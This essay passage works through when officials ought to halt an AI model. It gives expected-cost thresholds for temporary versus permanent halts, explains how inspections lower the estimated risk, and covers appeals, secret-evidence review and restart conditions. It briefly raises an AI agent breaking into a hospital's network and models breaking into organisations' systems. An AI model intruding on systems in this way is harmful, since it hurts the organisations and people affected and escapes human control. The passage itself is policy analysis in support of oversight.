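Nobody can measure p for a new kind of attack precisely enough to apply the rule mechanically. Someone who includes human extinction in L will get a threshold close to zero and want to halt almost anything that might contribute to extinction. The formula won't persuade that person to accept the risk, but to use it, both sides must say which number they dispute.

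### Why a short halt needs less evidence

Suppose that, with the same $100 billion at stake, cancelling a model for good would cost $10 billion and prevent half the harm. Cancelling is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 10 / (100 × 0.5), or 20%. A two-week halt costs only $200 million and gives inspectors a 40% chance of finding and fixing the flaw if there is one, so it is worthwhile above 0.2 / (100 × 0.4), or 0.5%. A suspicion far too weak to justify cancelling a model can therefore justify halting it for inspection.

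People have to learn or repair something during the halt. If the halt only delayed the model's use by two weeks, and so prevented 1% of the harm, its threshold would also be 20%.

Each clean inspection should lower p. If p starts at 5% and every inspection has a 40% chance of catching a real flaw, p falls to about 3% after the first and 0.4% after the fifth. That is below the threshold, so the halt should end after ten weeks at most. Later inspections will probably find less than the first, which is a reason to stop sooner. If officials keep renewing a temporary halt without learning anything, it has become permanent, and they should have to meet the higher standard.

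The same reasoning calls for more evidence before a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Reasons, appeals and a way back

Critics of the June order wanted published reasons, an appeal and a known condition for lifting it. Urgency is a good reason to postpone some of this. If an agent is breaking into a hospital's network, somebody has to stop it within seconds, and a hearing can wait. After a few days, though, officials have had time to write down their reasons, and a judge could decide whether the halt should continue while the case proceeds.

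Secrecy is harder to deal with because a full explanation could reveal the flaw to attackers. But officials can usually say what they have stopped, what kind of danger they are worried about, who made the decision and when the order expires. They could show the rest to a judge and to a security-cleared lawyer for the developer. The United States already has a court that considers secret evidence about surveillance, but it usually hears only from the government. A court that reviewed halts would also need to hear from the developer, who may know that the evidence is wrong.

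With a restart condition, the developer knows what to fix, and officials find it harder to keep a model off the market for an unrelated reason. In August OpenAI kept much of its Astra work paused until it could meet "a tougher security standard", in the words of Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Outsiders couldn't tell from that condition when the work was ready to resume. A more specific one might require that a named flaw be fixed and that independent testers fail to break out in a set number of attempts. The testers should keep some of their methods secret from the developer.

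At the start of an emergency, perhaps nobody will know enough to write such a condition. Officials could then set a deadline for writing it, and let the halt lapse if they miss the deadline without showing why they need more time.

Appeals usually protect only the developer. A company can sue over a halt, but people whom a release might harm have few ways to challenge it. Lehane wants companies to notify organisations promptly when a model has broken into their systems, but that helps only after the break-in. EU law offers something closer to an appeal against a release. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it suspects of posing a serious risk, and the Commission can then evaluate the model and, if necessary, have it withdrawn.
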